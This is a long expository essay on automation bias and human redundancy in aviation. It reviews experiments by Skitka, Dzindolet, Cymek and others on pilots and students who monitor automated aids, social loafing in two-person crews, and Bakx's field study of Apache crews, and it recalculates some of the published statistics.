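Too much trust in the system could also lead pilots to take on more risk, which is a separate problem from looking at the gauges too rarely. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect the system to save them might fly more aggressively, perhaps using the arrows on the display to judge how close to the ground they can go. They raise this as a possibility, not as something the test pilots had done. AFRL reported a similar warning from the director of the F-35 tests, who said pilots must not use the system "as a crutch".

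### Why a machine's mistakes stand out

Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist, and her colleagues studied how people respond to seeing automation make mistakes. They asked university students in Oklahoma to decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), some students received advice from an automated aid and others from a person. The students rated the automated aid more favourably, yet were more likely to neglect it when they should have used it. They also tended to prefer their own judgement to either kind of advice.

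Dzindolet argues that people expect machines to be almost perfect and other people to make mistakes. A machine's error therefore surprises them more than the same error by a human helper, so they notice it, remember it, and may judge the machine to be worse than it is.

In her framework, people also compare the aid with themselves and use it if they think it will do better than they would unaided. This can explain why the pilot in the storm relies on the alert despite having little trust in it. With no time to read the gauges, the pilot expects to do even worse without it. A prediction based only on trust in the aid would wrongly have the pilot ignore the alert.

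*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, studied how an automated aid's errors affect trust. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve them. An explanation can therefore make people feel they understand a system without making their trust better calibrated.

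Visible errors may have a narrower effect among pilots. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that a bad experience with one uncrewed aircraft did not make fighter pilots think worse of similar ones.

Pilots also notice some kinds of error much more often than others. A false alarm gets their attention, but they won't notice a fire the system has missed unless they look at the gauges. If visible mistakes reduce trust, false alarms should reduce it most, which fits the test pilots' concern with nuisance recoveries. Missed problems should reduce it much less, because the pilots most likely to overlook them are those who have stopped checking. A complacent pilot may keep trusting the system because they haven't made the few extra checks that would have revealed its errors.

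### Changing trust to control complacency

Ranes and colleagues cite several researchers who propose that calibrating people's trust will lead to the right amount of reliance. This proposal is most convincing when a pilot deliberately chooses whether to use a system. Pilots who expected nuisance recoveries had a reason to turn Auto GCAS off, and the engineers' work on false alarms removed much of that reason. The students in Dzindolet's study relied on the aid more when an explanation raised their trust. So trust can influence reliance, even though the Army questionnaires did not predict reliance.

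Complacency, by contrast, depends on where people look while they are busy with other work. The students in Skitka's desktop experiment underrated their aid and still missed many of the events it failed to announce. Lowering their trust would have made their estimates less accurate, and there is little reason to think it would have made them check the gauges. A pilot can doubt a reliable system and still not look at it if competing tasks draw attention away.

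How often a pilot should check the automation depends on how far it can be trusted, what else needs attention, and how bad a missed failure would be. Even two pilots with the same accurate level of trust should check at different rates if one is cruising on a quiet night and the other is refuelling from a tanker.

Deliberately lowering pilots' trust in automation may lead them to stop using a system that would have helped them, or to monitor it so closely that they neglect other tasks. The ASASI slides cite the crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk, which killed seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen, as a case of reluctance to use automation.

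A better test of the claim would change pilots' trust while keeping the automation and workload the same, and record how often they looked at the raw data. Dzindolet's experiments changed trust but measured whether students accepted advice. The Army researchers measured trust and use without changing trust directly. Neither design can show that a pilot who trusts an alert less will check the gauges more.

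## Whether a second crew member catches the error

A pilot busy with other work may stop looking at the gauges whether or not they trust the alerting system. Aviation's traditional remedy is to have a second person watch the same instruments. Before testing this remedy, Skitka gave the intuitive argument that two people should be about twice as likely to spot a problem the aid hasn't announced, and that at least one of them should notice when the aid's advice contradicts the gauges.

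The argument has four premises:

1. The second person looks at the raw data.
2. The two people miss different things.
3. The first person keeps checking as carefully as they would alone.
4. Whoever notices the problem speaks up, and the other person listens.

### What the argument requires of a crew

If the right engine is on fire and the alerting display stays blank, a second pilot can detect the fire only by looking at the exhaust temperature, the oil pressure or the engine itself. Watching the first pilot won't help, because the first pilot is doing nothing unusual.

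A second crew member who checks the instruments may still miss the error if both people tend to overlook the same things. A slow rise in temperature is hard for anyone to notice. Two pilots who took the same course may share a misunderstanding of what an automated mode does, and both are likely to be busy at the same moments, such as during an approach in bad weather. A loadmaster at a window is a more useful check, because they can see smoke even if nobody in the cockpit has noticed the gauges.

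A second person might also change how the first one behaves. A pilot who knows that somebody else is watching may check less, as people often do when they share responsibility for a task (social loafing). But company can also improve performance. Skitka cites a 1920 experiment by the psychologist Floyd Allport in which 93% of participants thought of more word associations with other people present than alone. Robert Zajonc later proposed that the presence of others strengthens whatever response a person already tends to make. If so, a pilot who usually scans the gauges would scan them more diligently beside a colleague, but one who usually follows the alerting system might follow it more readily.

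Finally, the crew member who notices the error has to speak up in time. If the alerting system misses a real fire, speaking up can help until the fire has done its damage. After a false fire alert, the second pilot has to read the gauges and object before the first pilot shuts down the healthy engine.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents caused by crews and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of them. But when a second pilot catches an error, there is usually no accident to review, so the figure doesn't show how often crews catch errors.

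### How much a second person could help

Suppose each pilot, watching alone, misses a proportion *p* of the problems that the alerting system fails to announce. If their misses are independent, so that one pilot's miss makes the other's no more or less likely, both will miss a given problem with probability *p* × *p*. Students with an aid missed 41% of the unannounced events in Skitka's desktop experiment, so 40% is a reasonable illustration. Two such people would both miss 16% of the problems, less than half of what either would miss alone.

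If their misses tend to coincide, the probability is higher:

probability that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two people's misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both people always miss the same problems. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of one person's results. Multiplying this variance by ρ gives the covariance of the two people's results, which is the amount that correlation adds to the probability that both miss.

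If each crew member has a 0.40 probability of missing an error (*p*) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, the probability that both miss it is 0.16 + (0.5 × 0.24), or 0.28. The second person then prevents half as many misses as an independent partner would. When ρ is 1, the probability is 0.40, the same as for one person alone, so the second person prevents no misses.

The calculation so far assumes that neither person relaxes because of the other. If ρ is 0.5, the benefit of a second person disappears once each person overlooks about one extra problem in eight, because raising each person's miss rate from 0.40 to about 0.52 returns the crew's miss rate to 0.40. Independent partners would still do better than one careful person until each partner's miss rate reached about 0.63.

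The formula also assumes that the two people are equally attentive and that they act on every problem they catch. If the second person is busy and misses 80% of the problems, independently of the first, the crew misses 32% (0.40 × 0.80). If the second person is as attentive as the first but only half of the second person's catches lead to action, the crew fails to respond to 28% of the problems, the same as when ρ is 0.5. The benefit can therefore become quite small even if no assumption fails completely.

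### Forty-eight pairs and forty-eight individuals

Skitka tested the argument with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They flew four simulated flights on a desktop computer, doing the same kind of task as in her comparison of people with and without an aid.

Every student or pair had the monitoring aid and heard the same warning that it could be wrong. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

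In each pair, the experimenters randomly assigned one student to be the pilot and the other to be the co-pilot. Both learned all the tasks, and the experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. The pilot did all the steering and pressed all the response buttons. The co-pilot helped to monitor and also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

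Across the whole experiment, students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly on either kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, described teams and people working alone as "equally likely" to make both. That wording is a little too strong, because the experiment could have missed a real difference.

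The experiment had no group working without the aid, but in Skitka's other desktop experiment, students working alone without an aid missed almost none of the comparable events. This suggests that without the aid, a partner would have had very little left to catch. Adding a second person did not noticeably reduce the misses that the aid introduced.

### What the null result excludes

Skitka's NASA report gives no separate averages for pairs and individuals, but its overall mean and standard deviation can be used to estimate how large a benefit the experiment could have detected. Skitka did not report the estimates below, which are calculated from those figures.

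An average of 1.85 omission errors out of six is a miss rate of about 0.31. If partners missed events independently, and the other premises held, both would miss just under 0.10 of the events (0.31 × 0.31). The average would fall by 1.28 errors, from 1.85 to about 0.57.

The standard deviation was 1.81, so with 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.37. An experiment has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about one error. The full benefit of an independent partner is larger than that, but the chance of detecting a benefit smaller than one error is lower.

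| If the second person... | Expected omission errors out of six | Reduction from 1.85 | Approximate chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| misses events independently | 0.57 | 1.28 | 93% |
| has misses that correlate at 0.2 with the pilot's | 0.83 | 1.02 | 78% |
| has misses that correlate at 0.5 with the pilot's | 1.21 | 0.64 | 40% |
| is busy and misses 80% of events, independently | 1.48 | 0.37 | 16% |

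The result is therefore good evidence against a second person multiplying the protection, at least in this task, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit. The experiment would probably not have detected a one-third reduction in omission errors, even though a partner who prevented that many would have been valuable.

The table treats 1.85 as the average for individuals, although that figure combines individuals and pairs. If the pairs had done better, the individuals would have averaged more than 1.85 errors and the pairs fewer. With independent partners, the gap would be nearer 1.5 errors, so it is even less likely that the full benefit went undetected.

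Independent partners who always spoke up in time would also have reduced the average number of commission errors from 3.25 to about 1.76, and the experiment had a better than 95% chance of detecting a drop that large.

However, one of the published figures must be wrong. According to Skitka's NASA report, 51% of participants made one or more omission errors. If the other 49% made none, an average of 1.85 errors would require a standard deviation larger than 1.81. The 51% may actually be the proportion who made more than one error, in which case the estimates stand. If the average is too high, a partner had fewer errors to prevent, and the experiment was less likely to detect the benefit.

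### Why the pairs did no better

The experimenters scored an omission error when nobody responded to an event, so an event the co-pilot never saw would count the same as one the co-pilot saw but did not mention. Because the experiment tested all four premises together, its error counts can't show which of them failed.

The simplest explanation is that the multiplication problems kept the co-pilots occupied. If a co-pilot never looked up from them, the pair's error rate would have been the same as the pilot's alone, even if nobody loafed, shared a mistaken belief or kept quiet. To confirm this, the experimenters would have needed to know where the co-pilots were looking, or at least how many problems they solved and whether those who solved more caught fewer events.

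A co-pilot who did look up had little time to help. If gauges in the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, as in Skitka's earlier experiment, the co-pilot had ten seconds to see the reading and tell the pilot, and the pilot had to press the right button before they ran out. A correct warning that came too late would have counted as a miss. Engine fires usually last longer than ten seconds, so a slow warning is more useful in an aircraft than it was in the experiment.

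When a direction was wrong, the pilot could press the button before the co-pilot had compared it with the gauges. Skitka describes no rule requiring the pilot to announce a response and wait for agreement. Aircrews who use the "verbalize, verify, monitor" technique do pause this way. The experiment is therefore a better test of adding an observer than of adding a trained crew member who must confirm an action.

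The pilot also had as much to do as a student working alone, because the co-pilot's arithmetic was an extra task that did not reduce the pilot's work. In an aircraft, by contrast, a second crew member can take over the radio or the navigation, which gives the first more time to look at the instruments. This could reduce errors even if the second person never looks at a gauge.

No pair had a member whose only job was to monitor. A co-pilot without the multiplication problems might have caught nearly every failure, as people did in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiments when monitoring was their only task. The comparison of pairs and individuals is therefore weak evidence about crews that deliberately assign one person only to monitor during a critical phase of flight. A transport crew could sometimes arrange this, but an attack helicopter crew under fire would find it much harder.

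Other features of the experiment should have favoured the pairs. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right, so a co-pilot who saw a contradiction could tell that the aid was wrong. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the pilot had no seniority over the co-pilot. A first officer who has to question an experienced captain about an ambiguous reading is in a harder position. These advantages make the lack of a clear benefit more telling, though they would have helped only a co-pilot who was looking at the screen.

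### Training about bias, instructions to verify and a prompt

The experiment also tested other ways of reducing errors. The experimenters gave the students, whether alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of instruction:

- Some heard that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and map.
- Some heard that they must check every direction.
- Some heard that they must check every direction, and also that people tend to rely too much on automated aids. The experimenters explained omission and commission errors to this group and how to prevent them.

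Separately, half the students saw the word "Verify" with every direction from the aid, and the other half did not.

None of this significantly affected omission errors. Only the training about bias reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directions (43%), compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could.

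The abstract of a 1998 conference version of the study gives the opposite result, that training reduced omission errors. This is probably a mistake, because the averages in the NASA report and the abstract of the 2000 journal article both show that training reduced commission errors.

It makes sense that training would affect commission errors more, because a wrong direction gives a trained student something to check at a particular moment. When the aid gives no direction, nothing reminds the student to look, so the student must check regularly throughout the flight to avoid an omission error. The word "Verify" appeared only with a direction, so it also could not draw attention to an event that the aid had failed to announce. It appeared with both correct and incorrect directions, so it did not help students tell which ones to check more closely.

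The most useful comparison is between students who received the bias training and those who were only told that they must check. Both groups were given the same instruction to check, so the difference between them shows what explaining the bias added. Skitka reports a statistically significant difference of 0.72 errors.

The published figures don't seem to support that. Skitka reports an F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training. F is the variation between the groups divided by the variation within them. Recalculating it from the reported averages and standard deviations, with 32 pairs or individuals in each group, gives about 3.8. The variation between the groups alone is about 12.6, so 12.80 may be that quantity before the division.

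With an F of 3.8, training still has a significant effect overall (p ≈ 0.03), and bias training is better than telling people that they could check, but the difference between bias training and the order to verify is no longer significant. The full analysis also included crew size, prompts and flight order, which could have reduced the variation within groups somewhat, but Skitka found that those factors had no effect on commission errors. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that the bias training as a whole reduced commission errors, but much less evidence that explaining the bias caused the reduction.

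### Professional crews

*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) reports a parallel simulator study that NASA ran with professional pilots in two-person crews. These pilots have experience with real instruments and with working alongside another pilot, so the study avoids the most obvious objection to using students.

The professional crews still made errors characteristic of automation bias. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify had a detectable effect on these errors. The crews' performance depended mostly on how well they did on a control flight and on how important the event was. The effect of importance is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that crews take a possible engine fire more seriously than a missed radio call. The students' button presses did not vary comparably in importance.

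However, the study had no pilots flying alone, as Skitka notes in her account of the student experiment, so it can't show how many errors the second pilot prevented. The study instead compared the crews with solo pilots from earlier research, mainly Mosier's 1998 study. This comparison is risky because the pilots may have differed in skill or experience, and even a small change in an event can make it easier to notice.

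The professional study shows that having two qualified pilots doesn't eliminate automation bias. But the direct evidence that crews do no better than individuals comes only from the student experiment.

Pilots in the professional crews also remembered signs of fire that had not been present during the false engine fire alert, as the solo pilots in the 1998 study had. Having a colleague who could see the same normal gauge readings did not reliably prevent these false memories. The two pilots may each have remembered the usual signs of a fire because they expected them. One may have mentioned a sign that the other then remembered seeing, or they may never have discussed the gauges.

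Each possibility weakens the assumption that two people miss different things, because the false alert gives both the same starting point. Investigators should also be careful when both pilots say that the exhaust temperature was high, because their agreement may come from the alert or from talking to each other. A flight data recorder can show the actual temperature, and a voice recorder may show whether either pilot mentioned it before the shutdown.

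### From these crews to military ones

Neither experiment appears to have included military crews. The study of professionals applies most readily to transports such as the C-17, but it didn't compare crews with pilots flying alone, so nobody can use it to estimate how many automation errors a C-17's second pilot prevents.

The student experiment is in one respect closer to a two-seat combat aircraft. Its co-pilots had demanding work of their own and could not press the response buttons, so they could help only by noticing a problem and persuading the pilot to act. A weapon systems officer concentrating on a targeting display is in a similar position, but has far more training than the students and a much stronger reason to check when an engine sounds wrong.

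## Effort, shared beliefs and rank in two-person crews

Skitka's error counts can't show why her pairs did no better than individuals. To find out, researchers need to know what each person checks and says.

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin recorded the checks in experiments, the earliest of which had students run a simulated chemical plant. Gwendolyn Bakx, a member of the Dutch armed forces, studied what the two pilots of an Apache attack helicopter notice and tell each other. The Berlin experiments provide better evidence about effort, and Bakx's study is more useful on shared beliefs and rank.

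### A quarter fewer checks

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people, all but one of them students, three jobs in the plant's control room. They used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change the fluid in a cooling system, and monitored an automated system. This system displayed its diagnosis of a reaction chamber, such as a high temperature, and the action it would take. To cross-check the diagnosis, a participant had to click on two readings. The chamber disappeared after five seconds if the participant did nothing, and each click added three seconds.

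Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner and learned that the two shared responsibility for the monitoring, although each still did the other two jobs alone. The experimenters said they would evaluate only the pair's joint monitoring, so a failure found by one partner would count for both. A movable wall separated the partners, and the experimenters told them not to talk.

Participants saw 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. Every diagnosis was correct, because the experimenters wanted people to get used to a very reliable system. The experiment therefore measured how often people checked the diagnoses, not how many failures they missed. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

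| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 31.72 |
| Each member of a pair | 84.56 | 59.44 |
| Both members of a pair together | 125.00 | 19.00 |
| Two independent people, each checking as much as a person alone | 137 | 7 |
| Two independent people, each checking as much as a member of a pair | 119 | 25 |

People with a partner checked about 25% fewer diagnoses than people working alone, who left 22% unchecked. If two partners had each checked as many as a person working alone, and chosen their checks independently, both would have skipped the same 5% or so (0.22 × 0.22). Together they would have checked 137 diagnoses, but the real pairs checked 125.

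The partners did not tend to skip the same diagnoses. Together they covered slightly more than two independent people making the same reduced effort would have, though the small difference could be luck. The drop from 137 to 125 therefore came from reduced effort. Shared mistakes could hardly matter, because the system never gave a wrong diagnosis for both partners to believe.

### How much the pairs gained

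Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but their result is weak evidence for this. The pairs' lead over individuals, 125 diagnoses to 112, was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). However, the pairs left 40% fewer diagnoses unchecked, which would be a valuable improvement in a cockpit.

The published F statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +31 diagnoses for the pairs' lead. An independent partner who didn't loaf would add about 25 diagnoses, the largest gain anyone would have expected. The comparison can't rule out a gain that large, or no gain at all.

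Even this range is probably too narrow. If the experimenters split the participants evenly, they compared only nine pairs with 18 individuals. That makes 27 scores, but the published test uses the degrees of freedom for 36 scores. The experimenters seem to have counted each pair's score twice, once for each member, which makes the comparison look more precise than it was.

The evidence that people check less when they have a partner is stronger (p = 0.03), though the size of the reduction is also uncertain, with a confidence interval, calculated the same way, of about 2 to 53 diagnoses. Cymek and colleagues also cite two earlier Berlin experiments that found the same kind of loafing. Those experiments couldn't show whether pairs did better than individuals, because people working alone already checked nearly everything.

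The pairs did best in roughly the first eight minutes, when they covered more than individuals. Then people working alone began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less, and the pairs' advantage almost disappeared for most of the remaining time. A transport crew may fly together for many hours, but a 48-minute experiment can't show whether the decline would continue over that time.

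People with a partner felt less solely responsible for the monitoring, as the experimenters intended, but did not report significantly less motivation to do it well. A pilot may check less without feeling less committed, so a crew's own impression of its effort is a poor guide to how much it checks.

Checking less could also have been sensible, because a second check of the same diagnosis adds nothing if the partner has already done it, and people could spend the time on the arithmetic or the valves instead. Cymek and colleagues didn't report results for those two tasks, so their paper doesn't show whether people used the time that way.

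The ban on talking limits how far the experiment's results apply to aircrews, because talking could make a crew's checks more complete or make both pilots less careful. Two pilots can agree that one will watch the engines while the other watches the flight path, so that they don't duplicate checks. A pilot who finds a fault can point it out. But a pilot who hears a colleague say that the engines look fine has a reason not to check them.

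### Feedback on each person's work

Cymek tested whether people would keep checking an automated system if they expected someone to look at their individual results. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored the system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only the team to be evaluated, while others expected individual feedback.

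People working in pairs who expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than an individual's. Those who expected individual feedback checked the system and found failures about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they outperformed individuals.

This suggests that the partners put less effort into monitoring because of how the experimenters had set up the evaluation, not simply because they had a partner. It also shows that a second person can add protection, at least when each partner has time to check and doesn't depend on the other to act.

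The harm from a 25% loss depends on how well each person monitors alone. Suppose a person alone catches 60% of failures, and each of two independent partners catches a quarter fewer, or 45%. The pair still catches about 70%. But if a person alone catches 95%, each partner catches only 71% and the pair catches 92%, so adding the second person makes monitoring worse. A pair and a person alone perform equally well when the person alone catches about 89%.

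Skitka's students, who missed almost a third of the unannounced events, were well below that level. If her pairs had loafed as much as the Berlin participants, an otherwise fully effective second person would still have prevented about half an omission error out of six, but her experiment would probably not have detected so small an effect. Loafing could therefore help explain her result, alongside the co-pilots' arithmetic, even if a second person helps.

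### Checking in turn

In many cockpit checks, the two pilots work one after the other. For example, one pilot diagnoses an engine fire and names the engine to shut down, and the other pilot confirms it. The second pilot has heard the answer before looking at the gauges.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied two people checking in sequence in another simulated chemical plant, where participants controlled the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Cymek (2024) summarises the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. In one experiment, the second person could not see what the first had decided, and neither loafed. In the other, the second person received the ratings of a highly reliable partner, checked much less and found fewer defects. The second person did not put the saved effort into the task they alone were responsible for,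 which counts against the idea that people loaf only to free up time for other work.

Cymek then ran two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists search mammograms for tumours. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, neither partner showed signs of loafing. When the marks were visible, the second inspectors spent less time searching than the first, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms.

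In all four experiments, pairs found more defects or targets than people working alone. The second check helped even when the second person loafed. These results are more favourable to human redundancy than those for two people monitoring automation at the same time, but the tasks differed in too many ways to attribute the difference solely to the timing of the checks.

The second person's behaviour when the partner's ratings were visible resembles automation bias. People can accept a colleague's conclusion, like an alert, instead of looking for evidence. If the first pilot says "fire, right engine", the second pilot may treat both the alert and the call as reasons not to check the gauges, even though the first pilot based the call on the alert. A second pilot who reads out the exhaust temperatures before hearing a diagnosis would give the crew a more independent check, if there is time.

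A partner's reputation probably matters too. Cymek describes an experiment in which people checked documents after somebody else. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first person was highly reliable, but not when the first person was less reliable. In another study, people searching for flaws in copper were told that their partner was very experienced, but this didn't change how many flaws they found. They could see that the partner found only 66% of the flaws. Seeing a partner's mistakes seems to influence people more than hearing the partner described. Pilots who have never seen their commander make an error may therefore check that commander's work least.

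### Whether more people can make a system less reliable

The general argument against adding people comes from Scott Sagan, who studied the safety and security of nuclear weapons and sites. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security.

Sagan gave three reasons why backups may not make a system safer. One fault can defeat all the backups at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. People may put in less effort because others share the job. They may also take greater risks because they count on the backup, much as researchers feared that fighter pilots might fly lower if they expected Auto GCAS to save them.

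Sagan also showed how loafing could outweigh the benefit of extra people. In his calculation, as Cymek and colleagues describe it, each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Two or three people do better than one, but larger groups eventually do worse. For example, if one person catches 90% of problems and each added person lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people would together catch about 94%, four about 91%, and five only 83%.

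Sagan's calculation therefore predicts a gain for a crew of two. It is a stronger argument against adding a fifth person to an operations room than against putting a second pilot in a cockpit. The 15% figure is also an assumption. In the Berlin experiments, people working with one partner made about 25% fewer checks or detections when they expected no individual feedback. When they expected it, there was almost no drop.

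Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that these mechanisms can make a system worse, but the outcome depends on how the modeller makes the guards behave. It can't show how often this happens in a real guard force or aircrew.

### What Apache pilots supply each other

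Loafing concerns how hard each person looks, but the second pilot must also be able to see or understand something the first has missed. Bakx asked how Apache pilots could do this for each other when they had similar backgrounds and the same training, and usually belonged to the same unit.

Bakx's study first appeared as a master's thesis, *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010). She and James Nyce published a journal version, *Is Redundancy Enough?*, in 2013, and it became a chapter of her dissertation, *Safety in large-scale socio-technological systems* (Bakx, 2016).

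Bakx spent one day a week for two months with a European air force's Apache unit. She interviewed six of the nine pilots in one flight group about how they navigated, and asked them to recall times when one pilot had corrected the other or helped without being asked. She then interviewed five senior members of the unit. She also watched about 20 hours of mission recordings, simulator sessions and mission preparation, including the tapes of a complete combat mission. She reported only findings that appeared in at least two sources, apart from a few examples she marked as single events.

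This method can show how pilots help each other, but not how many errors they prevent. Bakx didn't count errors or compare the crews with pilots flying alone. The pilots could also report only the corrections they had noticed and remembered, so a mistake that both missed would seldom come up in an interview.

In this unit, the pilot in the front seat commanded the aircraft and worked the sensors and weapons, while the pilot in the back seat flew it. The front-seater often looked at distant terrain through a sensor with a narrow field of view, while the back-seater watched the surroundings. This difference led to several useful corrections. For example, a front-seater might direct the aircraft to a position that looked good through the sensor, and the back-seater would reply that they couldn't go there because of something nearby.

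Once, a front-seater lost track of the wider situation after a long time at the sensor, and the back-seater pointed out landmarks outside. During a combat mission, another front-seater made a puzzled noise and moved the sensor uncertainly. The back-seater immediately asked whether they were looking at the south side, and the front-seater admitted having briefly lost track. The two had talked about their tiredness a few minutes earlier, which may have made the back-seater more alert to signs of trouble.

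Back-seaters also listened to the tactical radio and positioned the helicopter before the front-seater asked. Some scanned for targets, and the more experienced ones answered radio calls when the front-seater was busy. Front-seaters regularly checked a moving map to make sure the helicopter was going the right way.

These examples are better evidence for the value of a second crew member than anything in Skitka's experiment, where the pilot and co-pilot looked at the same screen. In the Apache, each pilot often had information that the other lacked, and knew enough about the other's job to see why it mattered. Front-seaters had all started in the back seat and still flew there occasionally. For complex missions, the unit also put the two members of a crew in different planning groups so that each would know things the other didn't.

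A pilot must know something about a colleague's task to recognise a mistake in it, but two pilots who know exactly the same things may make the same mistake. Bakx found no fixed balance between shared and differing knowledge. In debriefings, for example, pilots learned a common way of working but also gained more ideas about what might go wrong.

### Beliefs that both pilots share

The Apache's displays made it easy for the pilots to follow each other's work, but also gave them a shared source of error. Bakx saw one crew receive a new task by radio and reposition the helicopter without speaking to each other. The front-seater entered the information into the navigation system, and the back-seater flew towards the symbol that appeared on the screen.

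If the front-seater had entered the wrong coordinates, both displays would have shown the same wrong destination, and the moving map would have shown the helicopter as on course. In this case the back-seater had apparently also heard the radio message, and might have noticed that the symbol was in the wrong place. A back-seater who was busy during the call would have had only the display to go by.

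Some pilots told Bakx that "we do not navigate at all anymore with this aircraft". They were still responsible for reaching the right place, but they had come to see navigation as something the aircraft did. Two pilots who both think this way may both fail to check the destination, for the same reason a pilot flying alone would.

The silence between the pilots is also risky because, Bakx suggests, a front-seater who enters new information may assume that the back-seater has noticed it because it is on their screen. A spoken message at least gives the back-seater a chance to answer or ask a question.

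Dividing the work gives the pilots different views of the mission, but it has a similar drawback. One of them pointed out that each may assume the other is doing their job correctly. A pilot can make this assumption while working as hard as possible on their own task, even though it could look like social loafing from outside.

Sometimes a whole unit shares a gap in its knowledge. About seven years before the study, the unit had stopped flying mainly at low level, and most of its pilots had joined since. When missions began to alternate between high and low flight, the pilots had no specific training in switching between the two, and the unit did not recognise the problem at first. A crewmate from the same unit would probably have had the same gap.

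A larger group made a shared mistake during an exercise, when a formation of several helicopters accidentally entered a no-fly zone. According to one pilot, somebody had drawn a line on a map only to estimate the flying time, but it became the route. The pilot said that everyone involved in the planning could have stepped in, yet nobody discovered the mistake.

The line had the same effect as a wrong instruction from an automated aid, although no such aid caused this error. People worked from the ready-made answer without comparing it with the airspace restrictions. Rank and assertiveness could not affect whether anyone spoke up, because nobody had recognised the mistake. Encouraging junior pilots to speak up would have helped only if it had also led one of them to check the line. A single incident can't show how often several people overlook the same mistake.

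### Rank and the chance to speak

A pilot who notices a mistake may still hesitate to mention it. When Bakx asked directly, most of the Apache pilots denied that authority was a problem in their unit, but the subject came up indirectly four times. Bakx suspects that pilots were reluctant to admit the problem because their training rewards assertiveness. One pilot recalled flying with a highly experienced colleague when younger and worrying that a poor performance would ruin their own reputation.

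If the gauges are ambiguous, a junior pilot with that worry has a reason to keep quiet, because voicing a doubt that turns out to be foolish would be embarrassing. The junior pilot may also take the senior pilot's confidence as evidence that nothing is wrong. Silence can therefore come from deference or from an honest change of mind, and another person would find it hard to tell which.

The other pilot must also listen. One participant said that a suggestion from an experienced section leader in the back seat would carry more weight than the same suggestion from a young co-pilot. Giving more weight to experience may be reasonable when the question calls for judgement, but it is less reasonable when the junior pilot is reading a temperature from a gauge, because the reading doesn't depend on the pilot's experience.

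A commander who comments on everything can be as ineffective as a co-pilot who says nothing, because junior crew members may stop listening. One back-seater described commanders who kept giving instructions for things the back-seater was already doing. The back-seater said that a pilot eventually starts to filter out such comments and may miss one that matters.

This problem also occurs in health care. Cymek cites interview studies of health workers who check each other's calculations of medicine doses. The workers described a tendency to defer to authority and to neglect the second check when time was short. The interviews record what people believe happens, so they don't show how many wrong doses get through.

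Pilots sometimes stay quiet for reasons other than rank. On the mission tapes, the Apache pilots spoke in very short phrases when they were busy, and when one was clearly occupied, the other waited for a suitable moment to pass on information. This is usually good teamwork, because an interruption can cause an error. But the crew can't wait if the autopilot is flying the aircraft towards the ground.

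The unit also had what one pilot called a "golden rule" against discussions in the aircraft, which pilots were supposed to leave for the debriefing. Bakx observed many short corrections, so the rule can't have prevented those, but it leaves little room for a disagreement that takes more than a sentence to explain. A disagreement about whether to shut down an engine when the alert and the gauges conflict may be one example.

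Bakx warns accident investigators not to attribute every uneven exchange to rank. In this unit, the back-seater flew according to detailed procedures, so the front-seater could easily spot and correct departures from them. The front-seater made tactical decisions that often had no single right answer. Most corrections would therefore go from front to back even if the co-pilot felt free to speak. An investigator who knew only that the commander did most of the correcting might wrongly conclude that the co-pilot was intimidated.

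Hindsight can also make an explanation seem more certain than it is. The unit had lost two helicopters in six years during basic flying manoeuvres. One pilot thought that crews were more alert to tactical dangers than to the risks of ordinary flying. That would fit the experiments in which people stopped checking a system that rarely caused trouble, but the accidents don't establish it. Bakx points out that the pilot may have been looking for a lesson that would make the next accident seem preventable.

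## Training, accountability and display design

In Cymek's experiments, partners stopped loafing once each expected feedback on their own work. Individual accountability may therefore matter, as well as the number of people watching.

### Accountable for what

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They gave 181 non-pilots a simulated flight task with an automated aid and made some of them accountable, which meant they expected to have to justify their performance. Different groups were accountable for their overall performance, their accuracy, their response speed or how closely they tracked a target.

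Accountability for accuracy or overall performance reduced both omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not.

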